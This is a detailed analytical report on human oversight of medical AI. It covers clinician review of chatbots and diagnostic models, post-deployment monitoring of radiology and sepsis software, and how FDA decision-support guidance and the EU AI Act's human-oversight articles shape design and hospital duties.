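Each chat under live supervision occupies a physician who isn't treating the patient. Vedadi and colleagues mention a less intensive arrangement at the telehealth company Alan, where a general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each reply from a chatbot called Mo. They argue that clinician availability still limits any system of this kind, so they let physicians review g-AMIE's cases later. The Boston study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chats saved time overall or improved anyone's health.

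### When physicians consult a language model

A physician can also handle the whole case and ask a language model for help. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

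GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 92% result is mostly of historical interest. The gap between 92% and 76% is more instructive, because the physicians could consult a model that gave better answers and gained almost nothing from it. Lack of practice may be part of the reason. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in studies like this had never used an advanced language model.

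Practice and training may not be enough, however. *Augmentation or erosion* also covers a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The GPT-4 trial suggests that physicians make too little use of good advice. Teaching them to trust the model more would help with that, but it would also make them more likely to follow bad advice.

### Would the model do better alone?

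In August 2026, the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that human review is likely to make AI's performance worse once AI alone is consistently better than people alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their argument, which relies partly on Vaccaro's meta-analysis of 106 experiments and partly on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors blame people's tendency to override algorithms they know are more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

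They also cite results from systems newer than GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians in 56 difficult cases, but those physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which is a severe handicap when diagnosing a rare disease.

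In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Choosing a dose is a narrow task with regular feedback from blood sugar readings. Some of the gain may have come from adjusting the dose more often than a clinic could, so the trial doesn't necessarily show that the AI had better judgement than clinicians.

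Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Two of them also have a financial interest in the subject. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* accepts that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can beat physicians who have access to AI. It says that these tasks, like licensing examinations, isolate one part of a doctor's work and don't reflect the breadth or depth of practice.

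This objection is strong because by the time a case reaches a test, someone has examined the patient, decided which details matter and written them down. Real patients don't arrive with that work done. Two people in the Boston study had to leave it during the chat because one really wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, rather than the complaints they had booked their appointments for. AMIE's plans in that study were also less practical than the doctors', a weakness that a test of diagnosis alone would miss.

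But Emanuel's argument is still plausible when a physician has only the text that the model has already analysed, as in the clinician cockpit. g-AMIE's results are consistent with it, since reviewers tended to make the system's diagnoses and choice of tests worse. They did improve its recommendations for follow-up, so a better cockpit might direct their effort there and let them question or examine the patient before changing a diagnosis.

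## What can oversight added after installation do?

A physician who reviews an AI-written note can correct it, but somebody has to examine many cases together to find out whether the software has been leaving out the same kind of detail for months. A hospital can test the software on its own patients, watch for drift, review cases where software and reader disagreed, compare results with later diagnoses, and collect incident reports. These checks protect patients only if someone also has the authority to change a threshold or switch the software off.

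### Testing on local patients

In a local test, a hospital runs the software on its own recent examinations before anyone acts on the output. Staff compare its flags with known outcomes and adjust the threshold if necessary. They can also run the software silently on new patients, as Kelly and colleagues did in London.

A manufacturer's threshold can be badly wrong for a particular clinic. In a British regional programme described in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI's recall rate was 48.3% at the manufacturer's threshold and 13.0% after local calibration. An upgrade to the mammography machines' software then roughly tripled the rate, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each version.

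A local test is valid only for the equipment in use at the time. The Swedish study *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* concluded that programmes would need to recalibrate the AI after any change of screening equipment. Results can differ even between two machines from one manufacturer. When Kelly and colleagues tested the software on past British mammograms, it flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 British systems, found that image processing varied between sites and over time, though it didn't measure the effect on AI.

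A hospital can find out from a few hundred mammograms that a threshold flags half the women. But that sample would include only two or three cancers, too few to estimate reliably how many the software misses. The hospital can add old mammograms with known cancers, but these may have come from machines it no longer uses.

### Watching for drift

Once the software is in use, a hospital can track its inputs (such as scanner models and patients' ages), its outputs (such as the share of patients it flags) and how often readers agree with it. The hospital can measure all of these without waiting for confirmed diagnoses, so it can spot changes quickly. These changes alone don't show whether the software has become less accurate, since it may be flagging more patients because more of them are ill.

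Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried all three on chest X-rays at two NHS trusts, with two commercial AI products. To monitor outputs, they estimated from each patient's age and sex how likely the software was to report a given finding. For every X-ray, they then added this amount to a running total:

log(probability of the result if the odds had doubled ÷ probability if nothing had changed)

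Suppose the software normally reports a finding in 10% of similar patients. Doubling the odds would raise that to about 18%. To detect such a change, a running total goes up by 0.60 for each positive result and down by 0.10 for each negative one. The total tends to fall while the reporting rate stays the same and to climb if the software starts reporting the finding more often. An alarm goes off when the total crosses a limit.

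Luis and colleagues set the limits so that each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. A product that reports ten findings needs 20 charts, because each finding needs one chart to detect increases in its frequency and another to detect decreases. Staff should therefore expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed.

The outputs were stable for most findings, and the few unusual images mostly had quality problems. Readers at one trust accepted the AI's results more often over the three-month study, while agreement at the other stayed level. Luis and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects growing automation bias, but it could also mean that readers had learned to interpret the output. Nobody checked whether the results they accepted were correct.

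The study used old X-rays, and some of its authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. It shows that this kind of monitoring can run inside NHS hospitals, but it doesn't show that the monitoring prevents harm. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data too late, so the input and output results cover only one trust. A hospital investigating a slow decline would need to keep its data much longer.

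### Reviewing disagreements and later diagnoses

The most common check is to compare the software's output with the radiologist's report. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 American and European radiologists in 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* and found that people mostly made this comparison by hand. They had little time for it, and colleagues didn't consistently record errors.

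Language models could do much of the reading. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) applies them to radiology reports to check a triage tool for brain haemorrhage. The American College of Radiology (2026) uses a similar method in Assess-AI, a national registry. A language model extracts the finding from each anonymised report, and the registry compares it with the AI's output. Where the two disagree, radiologists can open the case at their own hospital. Hospitals can also compare their figures with national benchmarks and similar facilities, according to the College's *Assess-AI FAQs*.

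The college's announcement gives no performance results. Radiology Business' undated article *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully live in the registry and dozens more were preparing to join. It is therefore too early to say whether the registry helps hospitals find faults sooner.

A serious weakness of disagreement review is that it misses errors the report shares with the software. In the Nottingham experiment, readers using AI found a median of 39% of the cancers the AI had missed. A disagreement review would reveal those cancers but count the rest as agreement. If software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, there is no second opinion to compare, as *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out.

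An audit against later diagnoses can find errors that the reader and the software both made. In breast screening, staff match negative screens to cancers diagnosed afterwards and re-examine the old images. This is the best check on missed cancers but also the slowest.

### Incident reports and stop rules

Incident reports can describe failures that nobody thought to measure, but only if someone notices and reports them. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns against relying on these reports because reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

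In 2026, the American College of Radiology approved a practice parameter, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, that covers local testing and drift monitoring and tells hospitals to define stop rules. A stop rule might suspend the software if its flag rate doubles for two weeks, and name the person who can suspend it. Deciding this beforehand avoids an argument about when to suspend the software while it is still being used on patients.

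### Who does what at Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic's radiology department monitors 17 of its own algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most outline organs or process images, and few come close to suggesting a diagnosis.

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | Accept, reject or send back results from four of the algorithms |
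| Imaging specialists | Correct outlines of organs and blood vessels |
| IT staff | Respond to automatic alerts and investigate errors that users report |
| Monitoring team | Checks usage, failures and changes in scanners or patients every week |
| Radiology AI subcommittee | Requires a yearly review of each algorithm, including users' feedback |

One week, the count of scans processed by a brain MRI tool fell to zero because someone had changed the description attached to the scans and the routing system no longer recognised them. Staff ran the tool on request until the team updated the routing rules. A prostate tool also stopped receiving images after changes to the IT systems, and the team retired it because another model could do the job.

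A third problem took longer to understand. A tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024, but the failures specialists reported seemed unrelated. The team compared all the failures at the annual review and traced them to very large images with thin slices, often from new CT scanners. They stopped sending such images to the tool while they developed a new model. The failures lost specialists substantial time, since outlining the arteries took a median of 44 minutes without AI and 19 minutes with it.

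These faults were relatively easy to detect because the software produced nothing. Cook and colleagues still rely on people to notice when the software produces a wrong outline, and they don't report whether monitoring improved patients' health. Mayo released its first algorithm in 2019 but began systematic monitoring only in 2024. Before that, the team often learned that results were missing from the radiologists waiting for them.

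### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 2021, a team led by Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model (a test by outsiders on patients the developer hadn't used) and found an AUC of 0.63. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that in that test the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient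 Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

*Augmentation or erosion* notes that routine use hadn't exposed the problem. That isn't surprising. Staff saw the false alerts, but every warning system has some. Missed patients triggered no alert, and a doctor who diagnosed one had little reason to look up the score. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had already suspected an infection, producing an alert that looked correct but came too late to help.

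Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original.

The new version of the sepsis model still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study didn't measure whether the model saved lives.

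In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, more than 100 organisations still used the original version and 95 used the new one. Publishing evidence that a tool is weak doesn't get it removed from a hospital unless someone there acts on that evidence.

### How long does it take to notice missed cancers?

Suppose a screening service sees 20,000 women a year, about 120 of whom have cancer, and the software's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. Over a year, it flags 84 cancers instead of 96. The number also varies by chance, and the standard error measures how much:

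standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ number of cancers)

| Period | Cancers | Standard error, in percentage points | Size of the fall, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 | 12.6 | 0.8 |
| Three months | 30 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| One year | 120 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

If an AI tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% in a service that sees ten cancers a month, the tool will flag an average of seven a month instead of eight. Nobody could distinguish that difference from chance in a single month. If the service raises an alarm when a year's result is more than two standard errors below 80%, it will detect the fall about three times in four. A five-point fall would need four years of data to show as clearly as a ten-point fall does in one.

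The service also has to wait for interval cancers to appear before it can calculate sensitivity. With two years of follow-up, the results for women screened in the first year are complete three years after sensitivity began to fall. By then, the software has missed about 36 more cancers than it would have at its old sensitivity, though readers may have found some of them. With the 39 months of follow-up that Kelly and colleagues used, the wait is more than four years.

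A change in the flag rate is much easier to see. If the software normally flags 6% of women and the rate doubles, the difference is about five standard errors after one week. But a fall in sensitivity may barely change the flag rate. The software would flag about 1,200 women in an ordinary year, and 12 fewer flagged cancers would reduce that by only 1%. Kelly and colleagues saw substantial variation from week to week, which makes small changes harder to recognise.

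Pooling data helps if every hospital has the same problem, perhaps after a software update. Ten services of this size would together see 100 cancers a month, so a ten-point fall would equal 2.5 standard errors, though they would still have to wait for interval cancers. If the cause were a new scanner at one service, data from the other nine would mostly hide the fall.

### One patient or a pattern

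Oversight added after installation can reveal patterns of error, though usually after some patients have been harmed. Built-in review rarely reveals these patterns, but it can stop an individual error from reaching a patient.

| What goes wrong | What a reader can do | What added oversight can find |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks a harmless spot | Dismiss the mark before a recall | Usually nothing, from one case |
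| The software misses a cancer | Find it by searching the whole image | An interval cancer, months or years later |
| A new scanner doubles the flags | Dismiss the extra flags one by one | A higher flag rate, within about a week |
| Sensitivity falls by ten points | Find some of the extra missed cancers | The fall, after about three years |
| Readers follow more wrong advice | Little, if they don't know it is wrong | More agreement, without a clear cause |

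If ten radiologists share the 20,000 mammograms, the fall in sensitivity means that each misses roughly one extra cancer per year. Even a very attentive radiologist couldn't recognise that as a trend.

Readers' corrections can supply the data that monitoring needs. Mayo keeps the corrected outlines for three of its tools, and staff use them to study errors and develop new models. Some monitoring can also flag doubtful results before harm occurs. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate group of models that rates how far to trust a commercial tool's result on each head CT. A radiologist would still have to act on a low rating, and the extra models could miss the same bleeds as the commercial tool.

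### What can a hospital repair later?

A hospital can often fix a bad threshold, a routing error or poor training. It may also be able to hide the AI's marks until readers have recorded an opinion, if the viewing software allows it.

A new threshold can't fix software that ranks patients badly. The original Epic model's AUC was the same at every threshold, so the remedy was a new model. A hospital usually can't rebuild a commercial product, so it has to wait for the manufacturer to do so, buy another product or stop using it.

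Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and time to assess its output as conditions of effective oversight. After installation, training can give clinicians more knowledge, and a change of policy can give them more authority. Time is harder to add if the hospital bought the software to save it.

Oversight added after installation can't recover some evidence, such as readers' first opinions if nobody recorded them. Alerts can also change the data used to judge them. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis used by Wong and colleagues. They acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy. They couldn't test both versions silently because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

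Even whether a service can switch the software off depends on earlier choices. If the software replaced one of two readers, suspending it would give human readers at the example service another 20,000 readings a year, or nearly 400 a week. A programme that has already reduced its staff may have nobody to do them.

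## What do American and European rules demand of the design?

A product's design limits how a hospital can oversee its use, so regulators examine many products before hospitals can buy them. Under American law, the first question is whether the software is a medical device. The European Union treats a wider range of clinical software as medical devices and has also passed a law on AI that includes an article on human oversight.

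### Which software escapes American device regulation?

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without FDA clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four criteria, and exempt software has to meet all of them:

1. **Images and signals:** The software isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
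2. **Medical information:** It is intended to display, analyse or print information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations:** It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review:** It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

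The criterion on independent review comes closest to built-in oversight. To meet it, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs and, in plain language, how they built and tested it. The software should also show the relevant facts about each patient and flag anything missing. A doctor can then check whether a recommendation follows from a guideline or a trial. But all this material comes from the developer, so it doesn't give the doctor an independent basis for judgement. Examining the patient does, so a doctor who sees only the record may lack one.

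Software that analyses images fails the criterion on images, no matter how clear its explanations are. Analysis includes enhancing an image, measuring something in it or locating a suspected nodule, so Transpara and the head CT tools are all devices. In its guidance, FDA doesn't argue that images are riskier than text, and says only that it has regulated such products for many years. One justification may be that a clinician can look up a guideline but can't retrace how a neural network turned an image into a score.

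FDA treats text about an image differently from the image itself. A radiologist's statement that a BI-RADS 4 lesion is present counts as medical information, and so does the number of marks made by a legally marketed detection program. A program that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis may therefore avoid regulation in practice. If it also generates the findings from the image, as the report-drafting model at Northwestern does, it performs a device function.

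### What changed in January 2026

FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, limited the exemption to software that offered a list of options. Critics said this forced developers to invent options where clinical guidelines supported only one, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). Some also argued that FDA had added conditions not in the statute, according to the same law firm's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

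FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

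This is a promise about enforcement, so it is weaker than an exemption. A program that gives one specific directive still fails the criterion on recommendations and is legally a device. FDA could withdraw the promise without a new law. The guidance gives examples of cases with only one appropriate option, but it doesn't say who decides whether a case qualifies, or how.

A single recommendation probably makes oversight a little harder, because the doctor only has to accept or reject it rather than choose from a list. But a list padded with options nobody would pick isn't much of a safeguard either, so the critics' objection was reasonable.

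Under FDA's 2022 guidance, support for a time-critical decision counted against software under the criterion on recommendations. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency has dropped urgency from that criterion but still considers it under independent review. FDA reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

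The move has a practical effect because the new leniency covers software only if the criterion on recommendations is the only one it fails. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit. If it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it also fails the criterion on independent review, and FDA will regulate it. A sepsis alarm is a device for the same reason, even if it doesn't analyze images.

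On 7 January, the day after the new guidance on decision support appeared, FDA withdrew a document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The new guidance still refers developers to the international version of that document.

### Detection, diagnosis and triage

The FDA's regulations sort radiology software by its role in reading images. Most of it is in class II, the middle of three risk classes. A manufacturer must normally show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and that it meets special requirements for its type.

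| Role | What the software does | What testing has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks places the reader should examine | Readers find more with it, or find as much with fewer errors |
| Diagnosis | Assesses a finding, such as how likely a lump is to be cancer | Readers judge findings better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis | Does both | Readers improve at both |
| Triage | Alerts staff to examinations that may be urgent | The software is accurate and its alerts come soon enough to help |

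Transpara and Saige-Dx are in the combined class. The definition of triage software is unusually specific about design. It bars the software from marking a place on the image or removing an examination from the reading queue, and it keeps ordinary reading as the default for every case. A product cleared only for triage therefore couldn't sign off low-score mammograms without a reader. But the definition doesn't limit how long an unflagged scan may wait, so a scan with a brain bleed could still be read late if the software doesn't flag it.

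In a reader study, a panel of radiologists interprets the same past examinations with and without the software, usually several weeks apart. Researchers compare sensitivity, specificity or the area under the curve. This tests the person and the software together, which early laboratory studies of computer-aided detection often did not do.

A reader study still has the limits of any test in which disease is more common than in practice. A product could also pass on its average results even if readers using it found fewer of the cancers the software misses than they would have found unaided. For an updated version, manufacturers can often rely on comparing the software alone with the earlier version, so nobody may have tested how readers perform with the version they now use.

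### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, the "deployer". AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. That includes most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

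The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

Article 14(3) requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can achieve this by building measures into the system where technically feasible, by identifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. This resembles the earlier distinction between built-in and added oversight, but the legal category depends on who carries out the measure, not on whether the system can work without it. A stop button is a built-in measure under Article 14 even if the system can run with nobody present.

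In mammography, a provider could lock the software's marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion. It could also make the marks available from the start and tell radiologists in the manual to look at the mammogram first, the same kind of unenforced instruction that computer-aided detection relied on. The wording of Article 14(3) permits either design, unless an authority decides that the instruction is too weak for the risk.

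Article 14(4) lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Understanding and interpretation correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while overriding and stopping provide causal power. The reference to automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as decision support does. But the provider only has to enable people to remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not help much. Physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice in the trial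 described in *Augmentation or erosion*.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the law focuses on providers, it doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce. The criticism about context seems right, because even if a provider puts a warning on the screen, the hospital still decides how many mammograms a radiologist has to read in a shift.

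Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act shows that legislators can regulate what people do with a system's output. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No similar rule protects double reading, and a screening programme could replace one of its two radiologists with software without breaching Article 14(5).

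### What the hospital has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties as they stood in May 2026. As the deployer, a hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, though the article doesn't mention it. The hospital may decide how to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

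The hospital must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must monitor the system according to the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This resembles a stop rule with no numerical threshold.

The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short in breast screening, because missed cancers may take two or three years to appear and the programme couldn't compare deleted logs with those later diagnoses. It should probably keep the logs until the next screening round is complete.

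The 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. Legislators thought a stricter duty would be a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Article 26 separately requires overseers to be competent and trained.

### When do these duties begin?

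The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements. Medical devices come under Annex I of the Act. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and education. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same two dates from the amended article.

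The delay for medical devices is one year, based on a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL that gives the old deadline as 2 August 2027. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) instead gives the old deadline as 2 August 2026, which was the Act's general starting date.

A company that lawfully sells one copy of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Manufacturers of mammography software update their products often, so how long this exemption lasts will depend on which updates count as significant. The original Act also set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may matter to public hospitals.

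The main reason for the postponement was that supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests measures for complying with Article 14, but following it doesn't give a provider the same presumption.

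Article 14, on human oversight, may never apply in its present form to medical devices. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law already gives equivalent protection, and requires it to specify such cases by 2 August 2027. Those articles do not include the hospital's duties, which are in Article 26.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published in December to simplify device law, could bring a larger change. It would move medical devices to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, doesn't apply directly. The Omnibus moved machinery there but left medical devices where they were. In *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), Taylor Wessing expected the device reform to become the main forum for settling the overlap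 between the AI Act and device law. If the proposal passes, the strength of the oversight requirement will depend on what legislators write into device law.

### One mammography tool and one treatment adviser

Suppose a company sells a mammography tool that marks suspicious areas and scores each examination. Another sells a program that ranks approved cancer drugs for a patient, using the diagnosis, the patient's demographics and a database of clinical trials.

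| | Mammography tool | Treatment adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a device in the US? | Yes, because it analyses an image | No, if the doctor can review the basis of the ranking |
| What does FDA check before sale? | Tests of the software, often with a reader study | Nothing, if it is exempt |
| Is it a device in the EU? | Yes | Yes, because it informs a treatment decision for a patient |
| Do Articles 14 and 26 apply? | From 2 August 2028, under current law | From 2 August 2028, under current law |

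The treatment adviser is almost the same as one of FDA's examples of exempt software. The program in that example gives the doctor the full trial reports, summarises the strength of each trial, identifies the trials that best match the patient and shows the drugs' warnings. Another of FDA's examples ranks treatments for depression from a similar database but leaves out the full reports and doesn't identify the best matches, so FDA considers it a device.

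A developer can therefore get a treatment adviser exempted from regulation by disclosing more. This is a good incentive, but it means that FDA won't check whether the rankings are any good. The exemption might be hard to obtain for an adviser built on a language model if it couldn't show which studies determined a particular ranking.

FDA applies the same distinction to software that uses mammogram results without analyzing the images. It exempts a program that uses a woman's family history, earlier results and BRCA1 status (a gene linked to breast cancer) to suggest more frequent mammograms, as long as the doctor can review the basis for the suggestion. FDA regulates another program, which suggests follow-up after the annual mammogram, because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, the independence of its test data or the factors behind each recommendation.

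European device law has no equivalent exemption for software that explains its recommendations. A simple tool for searching guidelines may fall outside the law, but a program that ranks drugs for a particular patient generally won't. The mammography tool faces broadly similar scrutiny in Europe and the United States, but the treatment adviser could go on sale without review in the United States and still need an outside assessment in Europe.

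### Does an available check protect patients?

A product can qualify for the American exemption or satisfy Article 14 even if its users rarely check its output, because both rules deal more with what clinicians are able to do than with how they behave in practice. The exemption depends on whether the developer intends the doctor to be able to review the basis for a recommendation. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand and override the system.

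The Nottingham experiment suggests that these abilities may not be enough if nothing prompts an experienced reader to use them. Its readers were free to override the software, yet they found fewer of the cancers it had missed than when they read without it.

The treatment adviser has a similar problem. A doctor with a ten-minute appointment could open the full trial reports but couldn't read them in that time. In its examples of exempt software, FDA assumes the user has enough time and training. When FDA treats a decision as time-critical, it is mainly concerned with the urgency of the patient's condition, so software used by a doctor with a full waiting room would pass if the patient isn't in danger.

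These requirements are still useful. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County who overrode faulty scores had both the original records and permission to disagree. Good oversight needs that kind of information and authority, and rules can secure them even if they don't ensure that people use them.

Regulators have reasons for stopping there. Congress based the American exemption on intended use, the usual test of whether a product is a device, so FDA can't replace it with a measure of clinicians' behaviour. American law also generally keeps the agency from regulating how an individual doctor uses a legally marketed device. In Europe, a provider may supply the same product to hundreds of hospitals with different staffing, and it can't control their workloads. Liability for harm when a clinician follows wrong advice is a separate question.

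Measuring behaviour is also difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button works, but checking whether radiologists overrule the software at the right times takes hundreds of cases with known outcomes, and the result may hold only for the hospital where it was measured.

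Some existing requirements do cover how clinicians use the software. American reader studies measure what radiologists do with a product before it goes on sale, and FDA says that developers of exempt software may sometimes need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. After sale, manufacturers in both the United States and Europe must report serious incidents. The EU AI Act also requires monitoring by hospitals (Article 26) and providers (Article 72). But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to count how often clinicians follow wrong advice or reject correct advice.

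A provider could close much of this gap through the instructions for use, which hospitals must follow and base their monitoring on. It could instruct hospitals to record each reader's opinion before showing the marks and to compare it later with the final decision and the diagnosis. Providers may hesitate to give their customers this extra work, or to collect figures that might make the product look bad. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. It could include those comparisons in the template, but providers wouldn't have to use it.

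## Can the clinician carry the responsibility the design assigns?

American and European rules protect a clinician's freedom to disagree with software, but disagreeing can bring extra work and legal risk. *Clinician in the loop*, a 2026 BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may get unnecessary care. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable if the software turns out to be right.

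Their wider argument, which several other critics share, has three premises:

1. The design makes the clinician the final safeguard against the software's errors.
2. The clinician lacks the time, information or authority to catch those errors reliably.
3. The clinician still answers for the errors that get through.

If all three premises are true, clinicians have taken on responsibility without the control that would make it fair. But they have to hold for the same errors. A radiologist may have plenty of time and evidence to dismiss a mark on a skin fold, and answering for that decision is an ordinary part of the job.

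### Five versions of the argument

Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it, which lets hospitals adopt AI quickly while appearing to keep it safe. They argue that this moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. They also note that regulators check diagnostic AI in radiology but often don't check the risk scores that emergency departments develop themselves or the general-purpose language models that doctors use in primary care. The clinician's review may be the only outside check on those tools.

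Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in The Lancet that AI can spread existing inequities on a new scale, that a single reviewer may not notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, and that clinicians' working conditions prevent them from seriously questioning its output (summary reproduced in Pakenham-Walsh, 2026). They want AI to be one contribution to a clinical discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy AI to carry more of the liability.

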